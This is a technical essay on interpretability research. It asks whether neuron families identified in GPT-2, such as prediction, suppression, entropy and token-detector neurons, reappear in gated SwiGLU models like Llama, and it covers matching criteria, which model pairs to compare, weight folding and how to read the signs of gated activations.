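# Testing whether the neuron families found in GPT-2 reappear in gated models such as Llama

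## The GPT-2 neuron families and the gated layer in Llama

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is small by current standards and its weights are public, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, have studied it more thoroughly than almost any other model. Much of that work concerns neurons, the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers. Most neurons are hard to describe briefly, but a minority have a function that can be stated in one sentence. Researchers have grouped some of these into families, such as neurons that raise the probability of certain words or neurons that respond to only one word.

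Three papers describe the families. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) described neurons that respond to a single word in OPT, a series of Meta models with the same basic kind of feed-forward layer as GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) named most of the other families. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added one more and explained how another works.

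Llama, which Meta began to release in 2023, has a different kind of neuron from GPT-2, with an extra set of weights and a multiplication step. Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo also use this kind of neuron. We need some vocabulary and two formulas to ask whether the GPT-2 families exist in these models.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space are separate, so "on", "On", " on" and " On" are four tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

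Between input and output the model keeps one vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the current token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

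Here r(i) is the residual stream after block i, a(i) is what that block's attention layer adds, and m(i) is what its MLP adds. Attention carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately and contains the neurons. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons.

After the last block, a final normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the rescaled vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities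 depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

### One neuron in GPT-2 and one in Llama

A neuron's entire contribution is a vector that it adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 that vector is

GELU(w_in·x + b) · w_out

where x is the residual stream after a normalisation step at the entrance to the MLP. The neuron has an input vector, w_in, and the dot product w_in·x measures how far x points in that direction: large and positive if the two agree, large and negative if they are opposed, near zero if they have nothing to do with each other. The number b is a learned offset. GELU then bends the result. Its formula is GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), with Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its effect is to let positive numbers through and flatten negative ones. An input of 3 comes out as almost exactly 3,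 while −3 comes out as −0.004. In between there is a shallow dip, whose lowest point is about −0.17. The number that emerges is the neuron's activation, and it multiplies the output vector, w_out.

In Llama the vector is

Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

Swish (also called SiLU) has the formula z/(1 + e^(−z)) and nearly the same shape as GELU, with a dip to about −0.28. The important change is that a Llama neuron takes two dot products with x instead of one. The dot product with the gate vector, w_gate, is the gate value, and the dot product with the input vector, w_in, is the input value. The activation is Swish(gate value) times the input value. If the gate value is far below zero, Swish returns something close to zero, which usually shuts the neuron off. If the gate value is positive, the input value passes through, scaled up or down.

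Suppose the gate value is 3, which Swish turns into 2.86. With an input value of 4 the activation is 11.4, and the neuron adds 11.4 copies of w_out to the residual stream. With an input value of −4 the activation is −11.4, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. No GPT-2 neuron can do that, since its activation never falls below −0.17. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, treat this as a basic property of the design. A GPT-2 neuron reads one direction, and its activation is either positive or slightly negative. A Llama neuron reads two directions, and its activation can be large with either sign. (The gate value can be negative as well, which makes four sign combinations in all.)

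The vector before the nonlinearity is w_in in GPT-2 but w_gate in Llama. A method that uses "the neuron's input vector" could therefore use either w_in or w_gate in Llama, and w_in is arguably the worse match despite having the same name. Many implementations add to the confusion by calling the matrix of input vectors the "up projection" in both designs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), which covers both kinds of model, pairs Llama's gate projection with the up projection of Pythia, a family of ungated models in the GPT-2 style.

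In both GPT-2 and gated models such as Llama, the MLP's output is a sum over neurons of activation times output vector, apart from an added constant in GPT-2. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives the sum for the gated case. Analyzing a gated layer neuron by neuron is therefore as legitimate as doing so in GPT-2. There is also some reason to expect meaning in single neurons and not only in mixtures of them. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which Voita and colleagues give as a reason why features should tend to line up with individual neurons.

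Language models use gated layers because they improve performance. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several gated versions of the feed-forward layer in an existing text model. A gated neuron has three weight vectors where an ungated one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. After full training, the version with Swish in the gate (SwiGLU) reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, where lower is better, and the version with GELU in the gate (GEGLU) reached 1.633. Plain GELU reached 1.679, and ReLU, an older nonlinearity that sets every negative number to zero, reached 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *LLaMA* (2023) adopted SwiGLU, also to improve performance and with a narrower layer. This history gives no basis for predicting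 what kinds of neuron a gated layer should contain.

### The families

Gurnee and colleagues searched five copies of GPT-2, which differed only in their random starting weights, for neurons that activate on the same text in every copy. Only 1–5% of neurons did. Many of these had a clear interpretation. The families came from sorting them and from a separate study of the downstream effects of neurons' weights.

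Several families are defined using a neuron's vocabulary effect, which is the product W_U·w_out. A neuron adds a multiple of w_out to the residual stream, and W_U turns the residual stream into logits, so this product approximates how the neuron shifts the logit of each token in the vocabulary. It is approximate because it ignores the final normalisation and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

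A prediction neuron's vocabulary effect is close to zero for nearly all tokens and clearly positive for a small set of related tokens. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050).

Suppression neurons have the opposite effect. They lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave the other logits roughly unchanged. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis.

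A partition neuron changes the logits of most of the vocabulary, raising one part and lowering the other. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that do not, which shifts the odds between starting a new word and continuing the current one.

Entropy neurons are in the last layer, where they can influence only the output, and they have unusually large output vectors, yet their direct effect on the logits is nearly uniform across the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues showed that they act through the final normalisation. Such a neuron adds length to the residual stream in a direction that W_U maps almost to zero. The normalisation then scales the whole vector back to standard size, which shrinks the components that do affect the logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the model favours one over the other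 by about 7.4 to 1. Halving both logits lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1, so the ranking stays the same but the model is less confident. In one passage, GPT-2 Small reads the token "Mes" and wrongly predicts "otherapy" with high confidence, and an entropy neuron activates there and reduces the error.

Token-frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues introduced, also affect confidence, but they do so by changing the logits directly. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Their main example, from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, brings the output closer to those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more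 often than their frequency warrants.

An attention deactivation neuron acts on a later attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) rather than on the vocabulary. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. When it puts nearly all of that attention on the marker that opens the text, it contributes very little. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the output from that marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average output from other tokens. A neuron that steers a head's attention to the marker therefore in effect switches the head off, as neuron 3594 in layer 4 does to a head in layer 5.

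The last family is the token detector, which activates on one token or a few variants of it, whatever the context. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found a neuron for "title", "titles" and "Title", and others for "weather" and "school". In GPT-2 such neurons are called unigram neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues report that they are the most common type among the neurons that recur across copies of the model. They also list rarer related neurons, including one that activates when the previous token contains a comma and some that track position in the text.

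### What activates a neuron and what it writes

The token detector and its relatives are defined by the text that activates them, while the other families are defined by the effect of a neuron's output vector on the vocabulary, the final normalisation or an attention head. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, calls these two approaches input-centred and output-centred. It adds a type of analysis that compares a neuron's inputs with its outputs. This comparison identifies enrichment neurons, which add the direction they read, and depletion neurons, which subtract it.

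A gate affects different parts of the input-centred and output-centred definitions. Much of the method for the output-centred families still applies, because w_out and W_U play the same role in Llama as in GPT-2 and can still be multiplied, but the sign of the result is harder to interpret. A GPT-2 neuron hardly ever subtracts its output vector, so its vocabulary effect is enough to determine whether it raises or lowers the logits of, for example, year tokens. A Llama neuron with the same output vector raises those logits when its activation is positive and lowers them when it is negative. The weights still identify the set of tokens, but whether the neuron counts as a "prediction" or "suppression" neuron depends on its activations on real text.

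For token detectors, the difficulty starts with defining when a neuron "activates". In OPT, which uses ReLU, a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, so Voita and colleagues could count activations directly. In Llama, the activation is almost never exactly zero, a strongly negative activation changes the residual stream as much as a strongly positive one, and the gate value and the input value each have their own pattern. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* traces the habit of describing a neuron by its high positive values to rectified networks, where negative values really were inactive. A search of Llama that looks only at high positive values can miss a detector entirely or find only part of what it detects.

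### The question

The question for each family is whether a given gated model contains neurons that meet the family's definition and change the model's output as the definition describes. The definition must first be adjusted to allow for two readings and an activation of either sign.

Whether the families reappear in gated models matters because newer models use gated layers, while most of the work on neuron families has used ungated ones. In a survey of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that he updated in April 2026, Raschka (2025) describes SwiGLU, a gated activation, as having replaced activations like GELU. His *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, also have gated layers. The families were found in GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are all ungated. A follow-up on recurring neurons, *Universal Neurons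 in GPT-2* (2025), again studied GPT-2, using five models. Entropy neurons are the main exception, because Stolfo and colleagues also looked for them in LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B.

Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 gated models and questioned how far the GPT-2 and OPT findings generalise, partly because depletion neurons appear mostly in late layers of gated models but mostly in early layers of GPT-2.

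Newer evidence from a gated model suggests that single neurons are worth studying, although Gurnee and colleagues read the scarcity of recurring neurons as evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that called for a singular or plural verb, left about 200 neurons to run normally and fixed all the others at their average activation. The model's preference for the correct verb form barely weakened. If so few neurons can support a behaviour in Llama, it is worth knowing what each of them does, and a label from GPT-2 helps with that only if it is accurate in Llama too.

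## Choosing what counts as carrying over, and which models to compare

The claim that Llama has suppression neurons could mean that a particular GPT-2 neuron has a counterpart in Llama, or only that some Llama neurons lower the logits of related tokens. An experiment can refute the first claim without refuting the second, so a tester should choose a criterion before looking at any neurons.

### Five criteria, from strict to loose

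The strictest criterion requires individual neurons to match across models. If a GPT-2 neuron responds to "school" and little else, Llama must have a neuron that responds to the same text.

Under a less strict criterion, a family carries over if the gated model has neurons with the same weight signature. A weight signature is a pattern in the weights that identifies the family, such as the shape of a prediction neuron's vocabulary effect. Individual neurons do not need counterparts, so a Llama prediction neuron would count even if it were for a set of tokens that no GPT-2 neuron covers.

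Another possible criterion is that the neuron has the same effect under ablation. The tester replaces the neuron's activation with its average and checks whether the output changes as the family's definition predicts. For an entropy neuron, the model's confidence should change while its top-ranked token mostly stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues combined this criterion with a weight signature when they looked for entropy neurons in five model families, two of them gated.

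The two loosest criteria describe whole populations of neurons. The first is that the family appears at the same relative depth in both models, such as in the last few layers of both GPT-2 and Llama. The second is that it makes up a similar share of all neurons in each model.

The criteria are ordered by how much resemblance they require, not by how much they prove. Depth and share prove little by themselves, because two models could each have 2% of their neurons above some threshold, mostly in late layers, and those neurons could be doing different things. A weight signature is better evidence, but it shows only what a neuron could do to the output, not how often or how strongly the neuron activates. Ablation accounts for both, because it measures how the output changes when the neuron's actual activations are removed.

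We can therefore reasonably say that a family carries over when some neurons in the gated model have its signature, with signs taken into account, and ablating them has the predicted effect. (For token detectors, the activation pattern replaces the weight signature.) Depth and share then measure how similar the two populations are. Successful neuron-by-neuron matches are worth reporting, but failed ones shouldn't count against the family, because most neurons fail to match even between two separately trained copies of GPT-2.

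### How many neurons survive a change of random seed

Gurnee and colleagues wanted the most favourable conditions for finding matching neurons, to get a rough upper bound on what would survive larger changes. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, labelled a to e. Within each size, the copies differed only in their random seed.

They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. For each neuron in copy a, they computed the Pearson correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in copy b, in every layer, and kept the highest value. They repeated this with copies c, d and e in place of b. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For GPT-2 Medium, each comparison of two copies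 involves about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons.

The highest of 98,304 correlations will be well above zero even if no neuron truly matches, so the experiment needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other copy by a random matrix, which turned every "neuron" into a random mixture of the real ones. The mixtures contain much the same information as the layer, but none of them corresponds to a single hidden unit. If a neuron in copy a correlates as well with a mixture as with any real neuron, the correlation shows that the two layers hold similar information but is not evidence that the same individual neuron appears in both.

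The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two, averaged over the other copies:

excess(i) = (1/|M|) · Σ over m in M of [ max over j of ρ(i, j) − max over j of ρ̄(i, j) ]

M is the set of other copies, here b to e. In each copy m, ρ(i, j) is the correlation of neuron i with real neuron j, and ρ̄(i, j) is its correlation with rotated neuron j. If a neuron's best matches in the four copies average 0.78 and its best rotated matches average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used. They acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

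In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. A neuron that matched well in one copy tended to match well in all of them, so the low number isn't due to one unusual copy. Across all neurons, the gap between the best-matching and worst-matching copy averaged only 0.049.

The share of neurons that matched was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, or roughly 1,500 neurons and 460. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that larger models have fewer matching neurons, which would fit the two GPT-2 sizes. But size can't explain Pythia-160M's lower rate, because it has the same 12 layers of 3,072 neurons as GPT-2 Small. Both models are ungated and use GELU, so something other than a gate caused the threefold difference.

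The threshold matters even more. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* repeated the experiment on five copies of GPT-2 Small with 5 million tokens, comparing two copies at a time instead of averaging over four. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5, and 2.41% at 0.6. The rate at 0.5 had risen from 4.74% at the first checkpoint, so two models' rates could differ just because one was trained for longer.

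A low match rate between GPT-2 Medium and Llama is evidence that gating changes the neurons only if it is clearly below the rate between copies of the same model, measured with the same text, threshold and baseline. For example, if 1% of neurons passed when GPT-2 Medium was matched against Llama, that would be weak evidence, because about 1.3% would have passed against another copy of GPT-2 Medium.

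### A neuron-by-neuron match across a gate

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied the strictest criterion to gated and ungated models together. It matched neurons between several model families, including OPT, which is ungated, and Qwen2.5, which is gated. The five OPT–Qwen2.5 pairs ranged from about 1.3 billion to about 30 billion parameters. The study used only pretrained models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and any test of the GPT-2 neuron families should do the same.

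Dravid and colleagues first had to deal with the two model families splitting text into different tokens. One model might read "weather" as a single token and the other as "wea" and "ther". They cut the text only at the boundaries that both models share, and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. A neuron's two activations for "weather" in the second model become one number, which they could compare with the first model's.

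They then counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it is more lenient than Gurnee and colleagues' threshold, and its counts aren't comparable with the percentages above. To see how many matches the rule would produce by chance, they shuffled the text positions of one model so that the correlations compared unrelated tokens. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number didn't grow steadily with model size. With the text aligned, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

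The OPT and Qwen2.5 pairs followed this pattern, as did pairs of ungated families, so some neurons in ungated models do have counterparts in gated ones. The exponent can't be used to tell how many matches a gate removes, because a gate could halve the number of matches at every model size without changing the exponent. Dravid and colleagues note that the overall level of matching depends more on which families they compare than the exponent does.

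Their method may also undercount matches in a gated model. They give only the formula for an ungated neuron and don't specify whether they correlated Qwen2.5's gate values, input values or the product of the two. If they used the product, its sign could cause missed matches. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that large positive and large negative activations were about equally common in the gated neurons it examined in Gemma 3 4B, and that within each sign, a neuron was selective for a single input direction.

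A gated neuron's activations can be positive or negative, and a GPT-2 neuron may match only one of these halves. If it matches the positive half perfectly, and the two halves are equally strong and rarely active, the correlation between the two neurons is only about 0.71, because the negative half accounts for half of the variance. If it matches the negative half instead, the correlation is about −0.71, and a search for the highest correlation will miss it. Averaging activations within pieces of text loses more information, since 8 and −8 on neighbouring tokens average to zero.

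Under the power law, the share of neurons that match also falls as models grow. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give only about four times as many matches, so the share drops by more than half. Weight signatures change with size too. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the vocabulary effects of matched neurons were more concentrated on a few tokens in larger models. Comparing GPT-2 Small with an 8-billion-parameter Llama therefore mixes the effect of the gate with the effect of scale.

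### What differs besides the gate

GPT-2 and Llama differ in much more than the feed-forward layer. In the table, the entries for GPT-2 and Pythia mostly follow Gurnee and colleagues, and the gate types follow Gerstner and Schütze. The remaining entries are the settings usually given for each model family. These can vary by size and release, so a tester should confirm them in the exact model's configuration file.

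| Family | Feed-forward layer | Normalisation | Biases | Embedding and unembedding | Positions | Dropout | Vocabulary | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GELU | LayerNorm | yes | tied | learned | 0.1 | 50,257 | 124M–1.5B | WebText; OpenWebText for the five-seed copies |
| OPT | ReLU | LayerNorm | yes | tied | learned | 0.1 | about 50,000 | 125M–175B | mixed text, including parts of the Pile |
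| Pythia | GELU | LayerNorm | yes | untied | rotary | none | about 50,000 | 70M–12B | the Pile |
| Phi-2 | GELU | LayerNorm | yes | untied | rotary | 0.1 | about 51,000 | 2.7B | synthetic and filtered web text |
| Llama 2 | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | no | untied | rotary | not reported | 32,000 | 7B–70B | about 2 trillion tokens, sources undisclosed |
| Llama 3 | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | no | untied; tied in the 1B and 3B models | rotary | not reported | about 128,000 | 1B–405B | up to about 15 trillion tokens, sources undisclosed |
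| Gemma 1 and 2 | GEGLU | RMSNorm | no | tied | rotary | not reported | about 256,000 | 2B–27B | undisclosed |
| Mistral 7B | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | no | untied | rotary | not reported | 32,000 | 7B | undisclosed |
| Qwen2.5 | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | in attention only | tied up to 3B, untied above | rotary | not reported | about 152,000 | 0.5B–72B | up to 18 trillion tokens, sources undisclosed |
| OLMo (first version) | SwiGLU | LayerNorm without learned parameters | no | tied in 1B, untied in 7B | rotary | none | about 50,000 | 1B and 7B | Dolma, a public dataset |

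In a model with tied embeddings, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors is also the unembedding matrix W_U. Learned positions are vectors that the model adds to the residual stream to mark each token's position, while rotary positions act inside the attention layers and are not added to the residual stream. Dropout sets a random fraction of values to zero during training.

Each difference could affect some family of neurons. Tying changes W_U, which the vocabulary effect depends on, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated their count of prediction and suppression neurons on five Pythia models, which are untied, and found largely the same pattern. Neurons that track position in the text have an obvious source of information in GPT-2, whose residual stream includes position vectors, but a less obvious one in a rotary model. Biases matter for neurons that are rarely active. In GPT-2, the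 neurons that recur across seeds tend to have a large negative input bias, which keeps them off most of the time. Llama has no such bias, so something else must keep its neurons off. Dropout may matter for entropy neurons, whose strength varies between models.

Even the placement of normalisation can matter. Voita and colleagues found that most OPT models contained dead neurons, which never activated on the test text, and others that responded to only a few words or phrases. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons and lacked the same sparsity. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies LayerNorm after the attention and feed-forward blocks instead of before them. If it had also been the only gated model in the series, the gate would have looked like the cause of these differences. Comparisons with Gemma 2 need similar care because it normalises the feed-forward layer's output before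 adding it to the residual stream, which the first Gemma doesn't do.

### Which pairs of models to compare

No two families in the table differ only in the gate, but several comparisons can rule out other explanations.

Pythia and Phi-2 are the most useful controls because they are newer than GPT-2 and have rotary positions and untied embeddings, as Llama 2 does, but have no gate. If a GPT-2 family is missing from Llama and also from Pythia and Phi-2, the gate isn't needed to explain its absence. If the family is present in both of them but missing from every gated model, the gate is a strong candidate for the cause, along with RMSNorm and the lack of biases.

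OLMo helps separate the effect of the gate from that of RMSNorm, because it is gated but uses a form of LayerNorm. If a family appears in OLMo but not in Llama, its absence from Llama must have a cause other than the gate. Gerstner and Schütze included OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B among their 12 gated models.

Among these models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B are probably the closest match between an ungated and a gated model. They are similar in size, both have rotary positions and untied embeddings, neither uses dropout, and OLMo's tokenizer is a modified version of Pythia's. They still differ in their data, their biases and the order of their layers. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block work in parallel on the same residual stream, whereas in OLMo the feed-forward layer receives the stream after attention has added to it. A neuron in OLMo can therefore respond to what attention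 added within the same block.

Gemma provides only limited evidence about the effect of the gate. Its gate uses GELU, so comparing it with GPT-2 avoids the switch from GELU to Swish. But Gemma also differs from GPT-2 in its normalisation, biases, positional encoding and training data, and its vocabulary is about five times as large. Comparing Gemma with Llama can't show the effect of having a gate, since both have one, but a family that appears in both is not specific to one form of gate.

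### Twin models that differ only in the gate

A clean experiment would train twin models on the same data in the same order, one with GELU and the other with SwiGLU. To keep the parameter counts equal, the gated twin would have two-thirds as many neurons per layer, as in Shazeer's comparison. At the size of GPT-2 Small, an ungated layer has two matrices of 768 by 3,072 and a gated layer has three of 768 by 2,048, so each layer has 4,718,592 weights.

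Because gated models have fewer neurons, comparing them with ungated models by count and by share can give different results, so a tester should report both. An ungated model the size of GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and a gated model with the same number of parameters would have 65,536. If each had 1,000 prediction neurons, the share would be 1.0% in the first and 1.5% in the second.

Comparing one gated model with its ungated twin is not enough, because changing the seed alone replaces most individual neurons. Training five copies of each design with different seeds would give 10 pairs of ungated models, 10 pairs of gated models and 25 mixed pairs. If neurons match as often in the mixed pairs as in the others, the gate has made no difference by the strictest criterion. A lower rate in the mixed pairs would mean that it has. But if gated models also match poorly with one another, gated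 neurons are less reproducible in general, and the low rate would be weak evidence about the GPT-2 families in particular. We could also use the five copies to measure how much the size of each family varies by chance.

Moving from GELU to SwiGLU both changes the nonlinearity and adds a multiplication. A third set of models with GEGLU would separate these two effects, since GEGLU differs from GELU only in the gate. An ungated model with 2,048 neurons per layer would show the effect of reduced width alone, though it would have fewer parameters.

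Shazeer has already done parts of this experiment. His comparison included GEGLU and an ungated Swish, and he ran four shorter trainings of each version to measure the variation between runs. Unlike GPT-2, his models were encoder–decoders trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and he measured only their performance.

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, came closer while choosing a design for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture, each on 112 billion tokens of the Pile. One used GELU and another used SwiGLU, with its feed-forward layers cut to 5,456 neurons to compensate for the extra weights. Average accuracy over 27 tasks was 42.79% with GELU and 42.95% with SwiGLU. This similar performance makes the two models good candidates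 for comparing neurons, since neither is simply better trained. They say they made all their pretrained models public, but they report only one model of each kind, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have no seed baseline.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internals of GELU models with those of counterparts that used SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. It used stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers through a small trained layer. Joining a GELU model to a SoLU model, in either order, reduced performance more than joining two GELU models did. Changing the activation function can evidently alter what a model's layers represent, but stitching compares whole layers, so it can't identify which neurons changed.

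No one seems to have published a neuron-level study of a matched pair of GELU and SwiGLU models, though a small one could easily have been missed. For now, evidence about the gate has to come from models that also differ in other ways.

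## Reading a gated neuron: signs, scale and the choice of activation

The raw weights of any models need adjusting before they can be compared, because what a neuron reads depends partly on the normalisation step before it, and models normalise in different ways. A gated neuron also produces several numbers at each token, any of which could be called "the activation". A mistake in handling the normalisation or choosing the activation can make a neuron that promotes a word look like one that suppresses it.

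### Preparing the weights

The first step is to fold the normalisation weights into the vectors that read from the residual stream. In most models, LayerNorm and RMSNorm finish by multiplying each entry of the rescaled stream by a learned number, the gain. LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset as well. If n is the rescaled stream, γ the gain and β the offset, a reading vector w produces

w·(γ ⊙ n + β) = (γ ⊙ w)·n + w·β

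where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. We can therefore replace w with γ ⊙ w, add w·β to the neuron's bias, and remove the gain and offset from the normalisation, all without changing the model's output. Stolfo and colleagues did this for the input vectors and for W_U, which has its own gain from the final normalisation. In a gated layer the gate vector needs the same treatment. Llama's RMSNorm has a gain but no offset, and the first OLMo models have neither, so they need no folding.

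Ignoring the gain can make a neuron's input and output vectors look more closely aligned than they are. For example, w_in = (1, 1) and w_out = (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. But if the gain is (2, 0.1), the neuron actually reads the direction (2, 0.1), whose cosine similarity with w_out is only 0.05. For this reason, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, included the gain when they sorted gated neurons by whether the output vector points along the input vector or against it.

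Gemma's released weights store the gain minus 1, so the value to fold in is 1 plus the stored one. In a model with tied embeddings, the gain must be folded into a separate copy of W_U, or the input embeddings will change too.

Whether the next step, centring, is safe depends on the normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes everything in the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from the stream. A reading vector therefore picks up nothing along that direction, and whatever an output vector writes along it never reaches a later layer. After folding, Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the mean from both kinds of vector so that their inert components in this direction wouldn't distort cosines and other weight statistics.

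RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the mean of the residual stream can carry information. For example, LayerNorm turns a stream of (3, 1) into (1, −1), and a neuron with reading vector (1, 1) then gets an input of 0. RMSNorm turns the same stream into (1.34, 0.45), which gives an input of 1.79. Centring the reading vector would reduce it to (0, 0), which changes nothing in a LayerNorm model but disables a working neuron in Llama. A tester should therefore centre reading and output vectors in GPT-2, Pythia and the first OLMo models, and leave them uncentred in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma.

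Centring W_U has a separate justification. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so we can subtract the average of W_U over the vocabulary for each entry of the residual stream. This works with either kind of normalisation. Gemma 2 is an exception because it passes the logits through a squashing function before softmax, so a constant shift changes the probabilities.

Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 need one more adjustment, since they normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The gain of that normalisation should be folded into w_out. The normalisation also divides by the size of the whole layer's output, which varies from token to token, so no fixed weight can absorb that division. OLMo 2 has no normalisation before the MLP, so there is no gain to fold into its gate and input vectors.

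Comparing the next-token probabilities of the original and prepared models on the same text is an easy way to catch most errors. The probabilities should be identical apart from rounding.

### Which number is the activation

At each token, a gated neuron produces four numbers, whose names vary across papers and software. *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping unimportant neurons to save computation, names three. Gerstner and Schütze record all four in GLUScope, under names mostly taken from TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library.

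| Number | Formula | Name in *Prox* | Name in GLUScope | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | w_gate·x | none | hook_pre | the size and sign of what the neuron writes |
| Swish of the gate value | Swish(w_gate·x) | gated nonlinear activation | swish | the input value, which can cancel or reverse the write |
| Input value | w_in·x | up-branch activation | hook_pre_linear | whether the gate is open |
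| Activation | Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) | intermediate SwiGLU state | hook_post | which pair of signs produced it |

The product of SiLU(gate value) and the input value is the right number for any claim about a neuron's effect, because only that product multiplies w_out. A large input value or a clearly positive gate value does not guarantee a large activation. The activation is about −0.005 when the input value is 10 and the gate value is −10, and about 0.03 when the input value is 0.01 and the gate value is 3.

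The product loses information too. An activation of 0.54 can come from a gate value of 3 and an input value of 0.19, or from a gate value of −1 and an input value of −2. The neuron produces the same output in both cases but responds to very different inputs, so anyone testing what activates it needs to distinguish the two cases.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons' weight vectors into components that each stand for one concept. To simplify the input side, they used only one of the two reading vectors, the gate vector, because they considered the gating activation "mostly positive". That fits the large values, since Swish never falls below about −0.28 and has no upper limit. But across ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gate values at a token were zero or negative. The gate vector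 is a reasonable guide to what opens a neuron, but it can't show whether the neuron then adds or subtracts its output vector.

The choice can also change practical results. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a method for detecting factual errors from feed-forward neurons, builds its features by subtracting a reference quantity from each neuron's value. The paper compares three references: the gate value, the input value, and the product of the two without Swish. In Mistral, the gate value and the input value each detected errors much better than their product. The differences were modest in Qwen, and in Llama the input value was slightly better than the gate value but less stable. No reference was consistently best across the three gated models, so testers can't assume that the best choice for one model will suit another, and they should state which value each result refers to.

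### The four sign combinations

The table shows a worked example of each of the four sign combinations for a SwiGLU neuron, using a gate value of 3 or −1 and an input value of 2 or −2.

| Gate value | Input value | Swish of the gate value | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | +5.7 | adds w_out strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | subtracts w_out strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts w_out weakly |
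| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.54 | adds w_out weakly |

The activation has the same sign as the input value when the gate is open, and the opposite sign when the gate value is negative, because Swish is slightly negative there. For a given input value, the reversed activation is largest at a gate value of about −1.3, where Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28, and it shrinks as the gate value falls further. In Gemma, whose gate uses GELU, the four activations would be about +6.0, −6.0, −0.32 and +0.32.

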